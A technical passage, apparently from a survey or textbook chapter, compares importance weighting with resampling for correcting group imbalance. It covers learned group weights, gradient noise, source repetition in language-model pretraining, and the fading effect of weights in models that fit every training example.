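Suppose the model predicts one number for everyone, and outcomes average 0 in A and 1 in B, but the few training examples from B average 1.2. With equal shares, the model predicts 0.6, although the best prediction for the target is 0.5. If the validation averages are exactly 0 and 1, the formula gives responses of −0.12 for A and +0.12 for B, so more weight on A would lower the validation loss. The update multiplies each share by the exponential of minus its response times a step size. With a step size of 1, B's share falls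 from 50% to 44%, and the refitted model predicts 0.53. Further rounds bring B's share to 41.7% and the prediction to 0.5.

In this case the learned weights correct for chance variation in one training sample. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is optimal for the particular training set, whereas their definition averages over all possible training sets. The search can also fit chance variation in the validation data. If the training examples from B averaged 1 and the validation examples averaged 1.2, the search would unnecessarily raise B's share to 60%.

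Refitting the model in every round takes time, so some methods for choosing the sources of language-model training text instead update each source's share after a single training step. Das, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Less is More* that this can lead to exactly the wrong mixture. In their example, a model with one parameter θ trains on two sources, with losses θ²/2 and (θ − 1)²/2. The validation loss is the same as the first source's loss, so all the weight should go to that source.

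Suppose training starts at θ = −10 with a step size of 0.1. One step on the first source moves θ to −9, and one step on the second moves it to −8.9, which is closer to the validation optimum at 0. The second source looks better only because its optimum is further from θ, which makes its slope steeper there. If θ starts far enough from 0, updating the source weights after every training step moves all the weight to the second source. With enough training steps between weight updates, the weight on the first source gets as close to 1 as desired.

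For strongly convex losses, Das and colleagues show that the best number of steps between updates grows with the total training budget, so a larger budget favors fewer but better-informed updates. *FastMix* (2026), a method for setting the shares of data sources, lets the developer choose how many training steps to take before measuring the validation loss.

### Results on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

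Holstege and colleagues tested the two-level search as an addition to five existing methods. Three of them aim for the best average accuracy with all groups counted equally: a weighted loss, subsampling (which drops examples from the larger groups), and deep feature reweighting, which averages ten models trained on balanced subsamples of the validation data. Group DRO and Just Train Twice aim for the best worst-group accuracy. For each method and dataset, they compared its standard weights with learned ones over five runs. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in whichever accuracy the method aims for:

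| Method | Accuracy measured | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss | Average | +1.13 | +0.23 | +0.35 |
| Subsampling | Average | +0.82 | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Average | +0.41 | −0.02 | +0.37 |
| Group DRO | Worst group | +4.18 | +4.33 | +0.70 |
| Just Train Twice | Worst group | +5.61 | −3.67 | +3.80 |

Of the 15 comparisons, 12 show a statistically significant gain at the 10% level, and 8 of those are significant at the 5% level. If learned weights made no difference, one or two of the 15 would pass the 10% test by chance. The median gain is small, at 0.41 points, and all gains above 1.13 points are in worst-group accuracy.

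The learned weights often also improved the measure they weren't optimized for. With the weighted loss, for example, weights optimized for average accuracy raised worst-group accuracy by 2.9 points on Waterbirds and 4.0 on MultiNLI. But on CelebA, learned weights for subsampling left the average almost unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 87.6% to 83.3%. Someone who cares about the worst group should therefore optimize the weights for worst-group accuracy.

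The learned weights clearly failed in only one case, Just Train Twice on CelebA. They did no better than the standard weights even on the validation data, so the problem was the search for weights, not overfitting. The validation loss can have several local minima as the weights change, and Holstege and colleagues don't prove that their algorithm finds the lowest one. Just Train Twice normally tries a short list of values for how often to repeat the misclassified examples, and that simpler search worked better here.

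The comparison slightly favours the standard weights, because Holstege and colleagues tuned the penalty on the parameters for those weights and reused it for the learned ones. On Waterbirds, accuracy with the weighted loss depended less on the strength of this penalty when the weights were learned, perhaps because better weights partly make up for a badly chosen penalty.

All these results come from retraining only the last layer of each network, which other researchers had found sufficient for subpopulation shifts. Retraining one layer also keeps the computation manageable, since every round of the search requires a new fit and the inverse of H. It is unclear whether the gains would carry over to training a whole network. The results also cover only three datasets with five runs each, so they are better evidence of how much training runs vary than of how the method would do on other data.

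### How much validation data the search needs

The search moves the problem of small groups from the training data to the validation data. The Waterbirds validation set had 1,199 images, drawn at random. If each group had the same share as in the training data, about 14 of those images would show waterbirds on land, and those 14 would account for a quarter of the weighted validation loss.

Holstege and colleagues shrank CelebA's training and validation sets together. The gain from learned weights was largest with about 10% of the original data. Standard weights are noisier in smaller samples, so there is more to improve. With 5% of the data, the gain was smaller, probably because the search overfitted the validation set, which had only about 1,000 images, perhaps eight of them of blond men.

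Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, prove a bound that shows the same dependence. They consider a model trained by a version of Group DRO, with settings tuned for the best worst-group validation loss. The theory assumes a convex loss and a strongly convex penalty. The part of the bound that comes from tuning is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ln\rho}{n_{\min}}}$$

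where k is the number of tuned settings, n_min is the size of the smallest validation group, and ρ measures how sharply the trained model responds to the settings. If ρ stays the same, tuning four settings instead of one doubles this term, as does cutting the smallest validation group to a quarter of its size. More images from the common groups don't reduce it.

Shen and colleagues learn how far Group DRO's shares may move from equal shares and how much to shift the examples within each group. The shifts work as in the method that Jo, Kim and Chae tested on photographs with and without glasses. On three datasets with changes both between and within groups, the learned settings gave worst-group accuracies of 74.2%, 82.8% and 57.4%. A grid search over the limit on the shares and a single shift size for all groups gave 73.7%, 82.1% and 57.9%. With three runs each, these differences are within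 the noise. The main advantage of learning the settings is that it remains practical when there are too many for a grid search.

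## Weighting the loss compared with resampling the data

Once a developer has settled on a mixture, they can train for it by weighting the losses or by resampling the data. To make the 100 scans from B count as much as the 900 from A, they can multiply B's losses by 5 and A's by 0.556. Resampling instead draws scans from B more often, without scaling the losses. Both methods have the same objective, but they can behave quite differently when training uses small random batches.

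### Gradient noise

Suppose each training step uses one example. Weighting draws an example from group g with probability p_g, the group's share of the training data, and multiplies its gradient by q_g/p_g. Resampling picks group g with probability q_g and then draws a random example from it. Under weighting, p_g cancels in the average gradient, as it did in the loss, so both methods take the same step on average.

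If every step used all the data, the two methods would be identical. With small batches, the steps vary around their average, and this variation is the gradient noise. To measure it, let G_g² be the average squared length of the unweighted gradients in group g. The average squared length of a step's gradient, its second moment, is then

$$\text{weighting:}\;\; \sum_g p_g\Big(\frac{q_g}{p_g}\Big)^2 G_g^2 = \sum_g \frac{q_g^2}{p_g}\,G_g^2 \qquad\qquad \text{resampling:}\;\; \sum_g q_g\,G_g^2$$

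The variance is the second moment minus the squared length of the average gradient, which is the same for both methods. If gradients in both groups have a typical length of 1, the second moment in the running example is 2.78 under weighting and 1 under resampling. Near a minimum the average gradient is close to zero, so weighting needs batches 2.78 times as large to have the same gradient noise. For equal shares on Waterbirds the factor is about 7.4, so a weighted batch of 128 images is as noisy as a resampled batch of 17.

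In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues state as a theorem that weighting never has lower variance than resampling. Their proof assumes that the average squared gradient is the same in every group, and without that assumption the result can reverse. In the running example, weighting is less noisy if A's gradients are more than three times as long as B's, because the small weight on A shrinks the longest gradients. It is probably more common for the rare group, B, to have the longer gradients, since models tend to fit the larger group better. Resampling's advantage is then larger than 2.78 to 1.

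### Why rare, large steps do more harm

A gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the current parameters. A short step against the gradient lowers the loss, but a long one can go past the lowest point and end at a higher loss than where it started.

Let the loss on B be half the squared distance between a single parameter and its best value for B. The gradient equals that distance, so an ordinary step with a step size of 0.5 halves it. A weight of 5 makes the step five times as long, so the parameter moves 2.5 times the distance and ends up 1.5 times as far from the best value as it began. Resampling would replace that step with five ordinary ones. The gradient is recomputed before each, and after all five about 3% of the original distance remains.

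Timing adds to the problem, because under weighting a scan from B comes up once in ten steps on average, and the steps in between all move the model towards what suits A. Resampling draws the two groups about equally often, so runs of steps that favour either one are short.

### An, Ying and Zhu's example

The limit on step size is easiest to calculate in a model with one parameter θ. In *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients*, An, Ying and Zhu (2020) give group A a loss with its minimum at −1 and group B a loss with its minimum at 1. Each loss is a parabola on the side of zero that contains its minimum and flat on the other side. The overall loss therefore has two minima, and the lower one is that of the group with the larger target share.

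They call a minimum stable if the average squared distance from it does not grow during training. Near B's minimum only draws from B move θ. Writing d for the distance and η for the step size, the average squared distance after one step is

$$\text{resampling:}\;\; d^2\,\big(1 - 2\eta q_B + \eta^2 q_B\big) \qquad\qquad \text{weighting:}\;\; d^2\,\Big(1 - 2\eta q_B + \eta^2\,\frac{q_B^2}{p_B}\Big)$$

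The resampling expression does not exceed d² as long as η is at most 2, whatever the training shares. The weighting expression stays within d² only if η is at most 2p_B/q_B, which is 2 divided by B's importance weight. With target shares near one half and training shares of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the limit for B's minimum is about 2 under resampling and 0.4 under weighting. Weighting raises the limit for A's minimum to about 3.6, so under weighting a step size of 1 would keep the model at A's minimum and drive it away from B's.

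An and colleagues simulated this with target shares of 40% and 60% and a step size of 0.5. B's weight is then 6, and every draw from B doubles θ's distance from B's minimum and moves θ to the other side of it. A run that starts at 1.1 reaches −2.2 on the fifth draw from B. B's loss is flat there, so only A's examples move θ from then on, and they bring it to −1, where it stays. The average position does not reveal this instability, because it gets 30% closer to B's minimum with each step while the expected squared distance grows by 30%. With resampling, a run that started ten times as far from B's minimum stayed near it.

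The example is very artificial. Real models have many parameters, the examples in a group differ, and one group's loss is hardly ever flat where the other's has its minimum. The batch size of one matters too. Averaging over a batch divides the noise by the number of examples in it, and repeating the calculation for larger batches gives these limits on the step size for equal target shares:

| Batch size | Weighting | Resampling |
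|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 128 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

At a batch size of 128, the difference almost disappears. It would return for a much rarer group, so it helps to check how many examples of the rare group a typical batch contains.

Small steps do not remove the problem entirely. In another one-parameter example, An and colleagues used V-shaped losses instead of parabolas and approximated training by a continuous random process. Resampling makes the noise equal at both minima, so θ spends most of its time at the better one. Weighting makes the noise far larger at the underrepresented group's minimum, so θ keeps leaving it and settling where the noise is low. For target shares of 40% and 60%, their condition implies that weighting favours the worse minimum whenever B makes up less than about 55% of the training data.

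They also trained small neural networks with Adam, an optimiser their theory does not cover. One network predicted which bank customers would open a term deposit, using data with about eight refusals for every acceptance. The probability of ranking a random acceptance above a random refusal, averaged over ten runs, was 0.928 with no correction, 0.931 with weighting and 0.952 with resampling. For house prices, the average error was 12% to 15% lower with resampling than with weighting. Some of these gains may come from extra training steps rather than lower noise, because repeating the rare examples makes the dataset larger and both comparisons used a fixed number of passes through the data. If these were passes through the enlarged dataset, the resampled bank model took nearly 1.8 times as many steps.

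### Temperature sampling in translation

Multilingual translation gives a more realistic test, because languages differ enormously in how much text they have. The usual form of resampling there is temperature sampling, which draws each language with probability

$$q_g(\tau) = \frac{n_g^{1/\tau}}{\sum_h n_h^{1/\tau}}$$

where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 each language appears in proportion to its size, and as τ grows the shares approach equality. This is flattening in another notation: a temperature of 2 gives the same mixture as weights of one over the square root of group size.

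Li, Xu and colleagues trained models to translate from English into two languages, one with much more training data than the other. In one pairing, Czech had 56 million sentence pairs and Romanian had 600,000. The table shows how the temperatures they used affect Romanian, and how large the second moment would be if weighting produced the same mixture. It assumes that all gradients have equal length, in which case the second moment under sampling is always 1.

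| Temperature | Romanian's share of the draws | Equivalent weight on Romanian | Second moment under weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 18.1% | 17.0 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 28.8% | 27.1 | 8.3 |

In the experiment, the length of the gradient varied more between batches under weighting (variance 2.25) than under sampling (0.62). These figures are for the length alone, so they are not directly comparable with the last column. Validation loss on Romanian fell faster with sampling at every temperature above 1, and the gap widened as the temperature rose. Given enough training, both methods reached the same loss, as one would expect if noise slowed weighted training without changing its goal.

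Sampling also caused overfitting sooner. When the large language was French, temperatures of 3 and 5 made the model start to overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French, so no single stopping time suited both languages. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore use a schedule they call Cooldown, which trains at a temperature of 5 for the first half of the run and at 1 for the second.

They tested it on translation from English into nine languages, scoring the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The averages below come from the scores for individual languages:

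| Schedule | Three largest languages | Four smallest languages |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 throughout | 28.3 | 33.3 |
| Temperature 5 throughout | 26.6 | 35.9 |
| Cooldown | 28.1 | 36.1 |

Cooldown keeps nearly all of the benefit for the small languages and does little harm to the large ones. In a test with Chinese and Romanian, lowering the temperature from 5 to 1 worked better for Romanian than raising it from 1 to 5, although both schedules draw Romanian equally often in total. A heading in the preprint states the reverse, but the experiment beneath it and the abstract of the published version both support starting with the higher temperature. Schedules that lowered the temperature in many small steps did worse than a single drop.

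### Less noise but no new information

Resampling, larger batches and smaller steps all reduce gradient noise, but none of them reduces the sampling variance discussed earlier. Even if every step used all 1,000 scans, training would still fit B from the same 100 scans, and the effective sample size would remain 360.

Resampling just shows the same scans more often. If training draws N examples in total from a dataset of n, it visits each example in group g

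$$\frac{q_g N}{n_g} \;=\; w_g\,\frac{N}{n}$$

times on average. The importance weight is thus also the factor by which a group's examples repeat more often than average. After 20,000 draws in the running example, the model has seen each scan from B 100 times and each scan from A about 11 times. Weighting would show every scan 20 times but count each visit to B five times, so it rewards memorising B's scans just as much. It may take longer to get there, which is a matter of speed and not a protection against overfitting.

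### How often a small source can repeat

Developers of language models face this question whenever a valuable source is small. An influential rule from a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues is that training for about four passes over a dataset is nearly as good as training on new text. That study repeated all of the training data, and the limit can be much higher when only one source repeats and the rest is new.

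Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 models with 101 to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, they mixed 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German text with unlimited English. The loss on German was often lowest after the German text had been repeated 15 to 20 times. Whether a model began to overfit depended on the number of repetitions and not directly on German's share of the mixture. Larger models overfitted sooner but reached a lower loss before they did.

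To predict the best share, they treat r passes over D tokens as worth

$$D\,\Big[\,1 + r_1\big(1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\big)\Big]$$

new tokens, where r₁ is a constant fitted to the data. Early passes count almost fully, and the total can never exceed (1 + r₁)D. If r₁ were 10, for example, 20 passes would be worth about 9.5. Ignoring this decline is expensive. Measured against the best mixture, the shares recommended by a formula that counted repeated tokens as new wasted a median of 88% of the training tokens, compared with 26% for theirs.

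Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found much lower limits, with the best number of repetitions about 3 to 4 for medical text and Wikipedia, 4 to 5 for code and 5 to 6 for mathematics. The size of the repeated source may partly explain the disagreement. In their runs, the source made up 2.5% to 10% of all training tokens before any repetition, so six passes could fill more than half of the run and displace a lot of general text. In some of Sedova and colleagues' runs, the German text was only about 0.1% of the total, and 20 passes over it still left 98% for English. However, Li, Gu and colleagues found that the best number hardly changed across the source sizes they tested, which is evidence against this explanation.

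The two papers also appear to conflict on model size, since the best number of repetitions rose slightly with size in the second. But Li, Gu and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to the number of parameters, so the amount of *unique* text from the small source also grew. A developer whose source is fixed at 50 million tokens can't add unique text from it as the model grows.

Their other comparison tested whether repetition can replace new data by holding a source's share of training constant and varying how much of its text was new. For mathematics, four passes over a quarter of the text were nearly as good as one pass over all of it. For Wikipedia, two passes over half the text did slightly worse than one pass over all of it, and more repetition did much worse. New text was better in both cases, as one would expect if repeating text adds no information.

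Repetition can also make the small experiments that developers use to choose a mixture unreliable. A short trial run repeats a scarce source only a few times, so giving it a large share looks harmless, but a full run with the same share repeats it many more times. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed 117 million tokens of selected Wikipedia articles with web text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, a trial with a sixteenth of the full run's training tokens missed the best share by 85 percentage points. Shrinking both sources to a sixteenth as well, which kept the number of repetitions the same, cut the error to 10 points. This correction made the prediction worse for their smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. Ordinary extrapolation from four trial lengths was also accurate, but those trials together used 94% as many tokens as the full run.

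Other kinds of training allow more repetition. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), models already trained on general text could repeat the new data up to 64 times before overfitting. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that validation loss often rises well before performance on actual tasks drops, so a repetition limit based on validation loss may be too low.

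### Batches with fixed group counts

Drawing each example at random leaves the number from each group to chance. A developer can instead build every batch of 128 from 64 scans of A and 64 of B. This removes the noise from the varying mix of groups and leaves only the noise from differences between examples in the same group. In An and colleagues' example, where all members of a group are identical, fixing the numbers removes the noise entirely and raises the limit on the step size to 4.

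One can also keep the weights and fix each batch's group proportions to match the training data. A batch of 100 then contains 90 scans from A and 10 from B, with weights of 0.556 and 5. The batch's make-up no longer varies, but the ten scans from B still carry half the total weight. If gradients vary equally within each group, the variance of the batch gradient is 2.78 times that of a batch with 50 scans from each.

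Some software, including PyTorch's standard classification loss, divides a batch's weighted loss by the sum of the weights in that batch. This distorts the weighting when the number of examples from each group varies randomly between batches. With one example per batch, the weights cancel out. With eight, B's average share of the objective in the running example is about 36% instead of 50%, mainly because 43% of the batches contain no examples from B and give all their weight to A. Dividing by the batch size instead avoids this.

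### Combining sampling and weighting

Nothing requires the draws to follow either the training mixture or the target mixture. If group g makes up a share f_g of the draws, a weight of q_g/f_g keeps the objective unchanged, and the second moment is

$$\sum_g \frac{q_g^2\,G_g^2}{f_g}$$

The second moment of the gradient estimate is smallest when f_g, the share of draws from group g, is proportional to q_g G_g, the group's target share times its gradient length. Survey samplers use the same rule to set group sample sizes, with standard deviations in place of gradient lengths. If the target shares are equal and gradients are three times as long on B as on A, the best plan draws B 75% of the time, with weights of 2 on A and 0.67 on B. Its second moment is 4, compared with 5 for plain resampling and 22.8 for plain weighting.

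An and Ying (2021), in *Combining resampling and reweighting for faithful stochastic optimization*, apply this rule to individual examples. They draw each example with probability proportional to the length of its gradient and weight it by one over that length, so that every step is equally long. In their one-parameter test, this kept the model at the better of two minima, while ordinary training moved away from that minimum even though the data already had the right mixture. However, gradient lengths change at every step, and computing them for the whole dataset each time takes far too long. Group averages, updated occasionally, would approximate them with less computation.

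Weighting and resampling can be combined more simply when developers want calibrated predictions for the original mixture but their batches too rarely include the rare class. Google's teaching page *Class-imbalanced datasets* starts with data that are 99% one class. Keeping only one in 25 of the common examples raises the rare class to about 20% of the data, and giving the remaining common examples a larger weight corrects the resulting bias. A weight of 25 restores the original mixture exactly. This method discards data, and by the formula above it reduces gradient noise only if gradients on the rare class are more than about five times as long as those on the common class.

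### Smaller steps, clipping and importance-aware updates

The simplest remedy for noisy weighted training is a smaller step size. Near a minimum, the random movement of the parameters is roughly proportional to the step size times the gradient noise, so in the running example dividing the step size by 2.78 reduces this movement to about its level under resampling. Training then takes correspondingly longer. Comparisons between weighting and resampling should therefore use a step size tuned separately for each method, because otherwise the result may only reflect which method suits the chosen step size.

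Gradient clipping prevents occasional huge steps by shortening any gradient longer than a set limit, but with unequal weights it also changes the mixture. If every unweighted gradient has length 1 and each example's weighted gradient is clipped at 1, examples from A keep their weight of 0.556, while those from B fall from 5 to 1. B's effective share then drops from 50% to 17%. Most software clips the gradient of the whole batch instead. This has a weaker effect in the same direction, because the batches with the most examples from B often have the longest gradients. Clipping each example before multiplying by its weight would preserve the mixture here, but it would also allow steps of length 5 again. Under resampling, the gradients would keep their length of 1, so clipping at 1 would not affect them.

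Nikos Karampatziakis and John Langford proposed a more exact solution in 2011, in *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates*. They start from the idea that a weight of 5 should have the same effect as meeting the example five times in a row, and then divide those visits into infinitely many tiny steps. For a linear model with inputs x and half the squared error as its loss, the result has a simple formula. An ordinary weighted step multiplies the prediction error on the example by 1 − wη‖x‖², whereas the importance-aware step multiplies it by

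$$e^{-w\eta\|x\|^2}$$

This factor lies between 0 and 1 for any positive weight, so the prediction never overshoots the label. With w = 5 and η‖x‖² = 0.5, an error of 1 becomes −1.5 after the ordinary step and 0.08 after the importance-aware step.

For small steps, the two updates are nearly the same, and the mixture is the intended one. For large steps, the importance-aware update gives heavily weighted examples less than their full weight. In the case above, an example from B moves its prediction only 3.8 times as far as an example from A with the same error, instead of nine times. The formula also requires the prediction to be linear in the parameters, so it doesn't apply to a deep network. The nearest equivalent there is to take several small steps on the same example, which is close to resampling.

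## Why weights lose their effect in models that fit every training example

Weights matter when lowering the loss on one group means accepting a higher loss on another. In the running example, the first candidate model does better on A and the second does better on B, so the weights determine which has the lower average loss. A model that makes no errors on any training example avoids this trade-off. Its loss is zero on every group, so its weighted average loss is zero whatever the weights are.

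Large neural networks are usually flexible enough to fit every training example exactly, which makes them interpolating models. The Waterbirds network described earlier is an example, since it made mistakes only on new images. A larger weight on its few training images of waterbirds on land would have multiplied losses that were already close to zero.

Many different parameter settings usually fit all the training data, and they can give very different predictions on new data. The weighted loss is zero for all of these settings, so it can't rank them, but the weights might still matter by influencing which one gradient descent reaches.

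### A proof for linear models

For a linear model trained with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that the weights have no such influence. The model predicts θ·x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their parameters. It has more parameters than there are training examples, and the training inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. With weight w_i on example i and step size η, one step of gradient descent is

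$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_i w_i\,(\theta_t\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

The weight and the bracket are both numbers, so each step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. The total change since the start is therefore a sum of multiples of the training inputs, whatever the weights are. The set of all such sums is called the span of the inputs.

Only one of the points that training can reach in this way fits all the data. Suppose two did, and let d be the difference between them. Both give the same prediction on every training input, so d·x_i = 0 for every i. But d is a sum of multiples of the x_i, so d·d = 0, and d is zero. If the training loss falls to zero, the parameters therefore converge to this point, which depends on the starting point, the inputs and the targets, but not on the importance weights.

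Zhai and colleagues also prove that the loss falls to zero if the steps are small enough and each weight settles at a positive value. The weights may change during training, so the result covers Group DRO as well as fixed weights. The span argument applies to resampling too, because drawing an example more often only adds further multiples of the same input. Deleting an example, however, can make training end at a different solution, because the model no longer has to fit that example.

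### The proof in numbers

Take two training examples with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) and targets 0 and 1. The first parameter must be 0 to fit the first example, and the second must then be 1 to fit the second example. The third parameter can be anything, so (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 5) and infinitely many other settings fit both examples.

Training starts at (0, 0, 0). Both inputs have a zero in third place, so no step ever changes the third parameter, and every positive weighting ends at (0, 1, 0). These are the model's predictions for the two examples with a step size of 0.05:

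| Weights on the two examples | After 20 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.28 and 0.77 | 0.00 and 1.00 |
| 1 and 9 | 0.31 and 0.98 | 0.00 and 1.00 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.04 and 0.65 | 0.00 and 1.00 |

After 20 steps, only the example with the larger weight is close to its target, but after 500 steps the weights make no visible difference. If the model had only the first parameter, it would have to predict the same number for both examples, like the one-number model from earlier sections. With weights of 1 and 9, that prediction would settle at 0.9. The second parameter lets the model fit both examples.

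Zhai and colleagues ran a similar test on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. Ordinary training, equal group weights and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

### Classification and the maximum margin

Classifiers need a separate argument because their usual loss, the logistic loss, never reaches zero. If a linear classifier gets every training example right, doubling all its parameters makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss. The parameters therefore grow for as long as training continues. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the direction in which they grow is then what matters, because it determines the boundary between the classes.

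Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that the direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, which maximizes the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example (the margin). The theorem requires separable data, meaning that some linear boundary classifies every training example correctly.

Let u be the model's output in favour of an example's correct class. When u is large, the example's loss and its effect on the parameters are both about e^(−u). An example with u = 10 therefore has about 150 times the effect of one with u = 15. As the outputs grow, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the gradient and determine the direction in which the parameters move.

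A weight of w changes this pull to

$$w\,e^{-u} = e^{-(u-\ln w)}$$

which is the same as subtracting ln w from the output. For a weight of 9 this is about 2.2, a large change when the outputs are around 3 and a negligible one when they are around 300.

Suppose the training data consist of one example from class A at x = −1 and one from class B at x = 1, and the model predicts B when its output, ax + b, is positive. If B has nine times the weight of A, the approximate loss for any given a is lowest at b = ½ ln 9, or about 1.1. The boundary is then at x = −1.1/a, which gives B more than half of the space between the two examples. As a grows, the boundary moves from −0.55 at a = 2 to −0.22 at a = 5 and −0.11 at a = 10. It approaches 0, the maximum-margin boundary, where it would have been without weights. But a grows only with the logarithm of the training time, so going from 5 to 10 takes about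 150 times as much training.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that linear classifiers trained on separable data approach the maximum-margin direction under any fixed positive weights. Their gap from that direction shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t after t steps, as it does without weights. The weights affect only the size of the gap during training. It tends to be smaller when the examples nearest the boundary have the largest weights, but there is no particular reason for group weights to follow that pattern.

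This is consistent with the earlier rule that class weights multiply the odds of every prediction by w₁/w₀. That rule describes the best possible prediction when the same input can belong to either class. In a separable training set, the loss is lowest when the odds in favour of each example's own label are infinite, and multiplying them by w₁/w₀ leaves them infinite.

The shared end point, the maximum-margin classifier, can do very badly on a rare class while making no training errors. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, analysed simulated data with far more features than examples. They found that this happens because noise from the common classes' examples comes to dominate the parameters that should recognise the rare class.

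### From linear models to networks

Xu and colleagues extend part of their result to neural networks in which multiplying all the parameters by some factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Many standard networks without bias terms have this property. If such a network classifies every training example correctly, and training includes a penalty on the size of the parameters, the margin approaches its largest possible value as the penalty shrinks toward zero, whatever importance weights are used. The margin is the smallest output in favour of a correct label, after the parameters are rescaled to a fixed length. *Position* (2026) describes experiments by Lyu and Li in which the margins of image classifiers kept growing during training, as this theory predicts. But two networks with equal margins can still classify new images differently, so the result doesn't show that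 weighted and unweighted training produce the same network.

Zhai and colleagues do compare the predictions themselves, for very wide networks trained with squared loss. In such a network, each parameter moves so little during training that the network behaves almost like a linear model. The features of this linear model are the gradients of the network's output at the start of training, which stay fixed, so the span argument applies to them. For a network with m units in each layer, the final difference between the weighted and unweighted predictions on any input of limited size is at most proportional to

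$$m^{-1/4}$$

Halving this bound takes a network 16 times as wide.

The theorem assumes a fully connected network with smooth activation functions and a last layer whose weights start at zero. It also assumes that the training steps are small, that training continues indefinitely, and that the gradients for the different training examples are linearly independent. Finally, each importance weight must settle at a positive value. The weights in Group DRO change throughout training, but they did settle in the six-image test.

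For classification, Zhai and colleagues extend the maximum-margin result to weights that change during training and then converge, but only for linear models. With logistic loss and no penalty, a network's parameters grow without limit, so the linear approximation becomes inaccurate and the proof for wide networks no longer applies.

### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

Interest in this problem began when Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, ran an experiment to see whether the maximum-margin theorem for linear models also describes ordinary deep networks. They trained a small convolutional network, a standard design for images, to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each from CIFAR-10. They varied the ratio between the two class weights from 1:256 to 256:1, trained each network for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), and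 repeated each setting with nine random starting points.

Early in training, networks with a larger weight on dogs classified more of the test images as dogs. This effect faded, and after 1,000 epochs the weights had no clear relation to the share of images classified as dogs. This was true for the cat and dog test images, photographs from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, and random noise.

Models with similar totals can still label individual images differently, so Byrd and Lipton also compared the labels. For each of the 17 weightings, they took a majority vote over the nine runs. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of runs with the same weights but different random starting points. Changing the weights therefore seems to have mattered no more than changing the starting point, although the majority votes raise the 82% figure by removing some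 random variation.

Cats and dogs are easy to tell apart in principle, so the correct labels don't depend on how common each animal is, which might explain why the weights had no meaningful effect. To test this, Byrd and Lipton made the relation between image and label noisy by giving 5% of the training images in each class the wrong label. The network memorised the wrong labels along with the right ones, and the weights still had no meaningful effect.

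The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the most unequal weights, the share of pairs that BERT judged to match took more than 100 epochs to stabilise. People normally train BERT on such a task for three or four epochs, so the weights would still have had an effect after a normal training run.

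A residual network, a deeper design with shortcuts between layers, was an exception. The weights still affected it after 1,000 epochs, but only when it used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network during training. Byrd and Lipton could not identify the mechanism. A penalty on the squares of the parameters also preserved some of the effect.

In the main experiment, both classes had the same number of images, so the weights had no imbalance to correct. In a further test, Byrd and Lipton created an imbalance by removing images of one animal. The networks then classified more test images as the other animal, and weighting the losses to compensate did not correct this. This fits the span argument, in which deleting examples can move the end point but reweighting them cannot.

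### A replication in 2025

Vo and Truong (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment with the same network design, weight ratios of up to 128:1 and 500 epochs. By about epoch 230, the models classified roughly half of the test images as dogs, the true share, whatever the weighting. When Vo and Truong created an imbalance by removing images, weighting again failed to correct it.

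The replication used only three runs per setting and the same photographs as the original, so it adds little evidence about other data or larger networks. It also included a new test, in which networks had to separate animals from vehicles while the mix of cats and dogs, or of cars and trucks, changed between training and testing. All the networks scored about 50%, no better than guessing, so this test gives no evidence about the effect of weights.

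Another of their results doesn't fit the general pattern. On artificial data shaped like two interlocking half-moons, with ten times as many examples of one class as of the other, weights clearly helped a small network even after 10,000 epochs. The network is flexible enough to separate the half-moons, so in theory the advantage should eventually disappear. The boundary converges so slowly that the network may not have trained for long enough.

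### Models that see each example about once

The argument requires the training loss to approach zero, which took many passes through the data in the experiments above. Developers usually train large language models on most of their text only once or a few times. On a first pass, the model predicts text it has not seen, so its loss stays well above zero and the sources still compete for its limited capacity and training time.

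In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested weights under these conditions. They trained models with about 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, seven-eighths general web text and one-eighth mathematics. Every run used the same text in the same order. Some runs gave the mathematics losses a larger weight after the first 20,000 of 57,220 steps.

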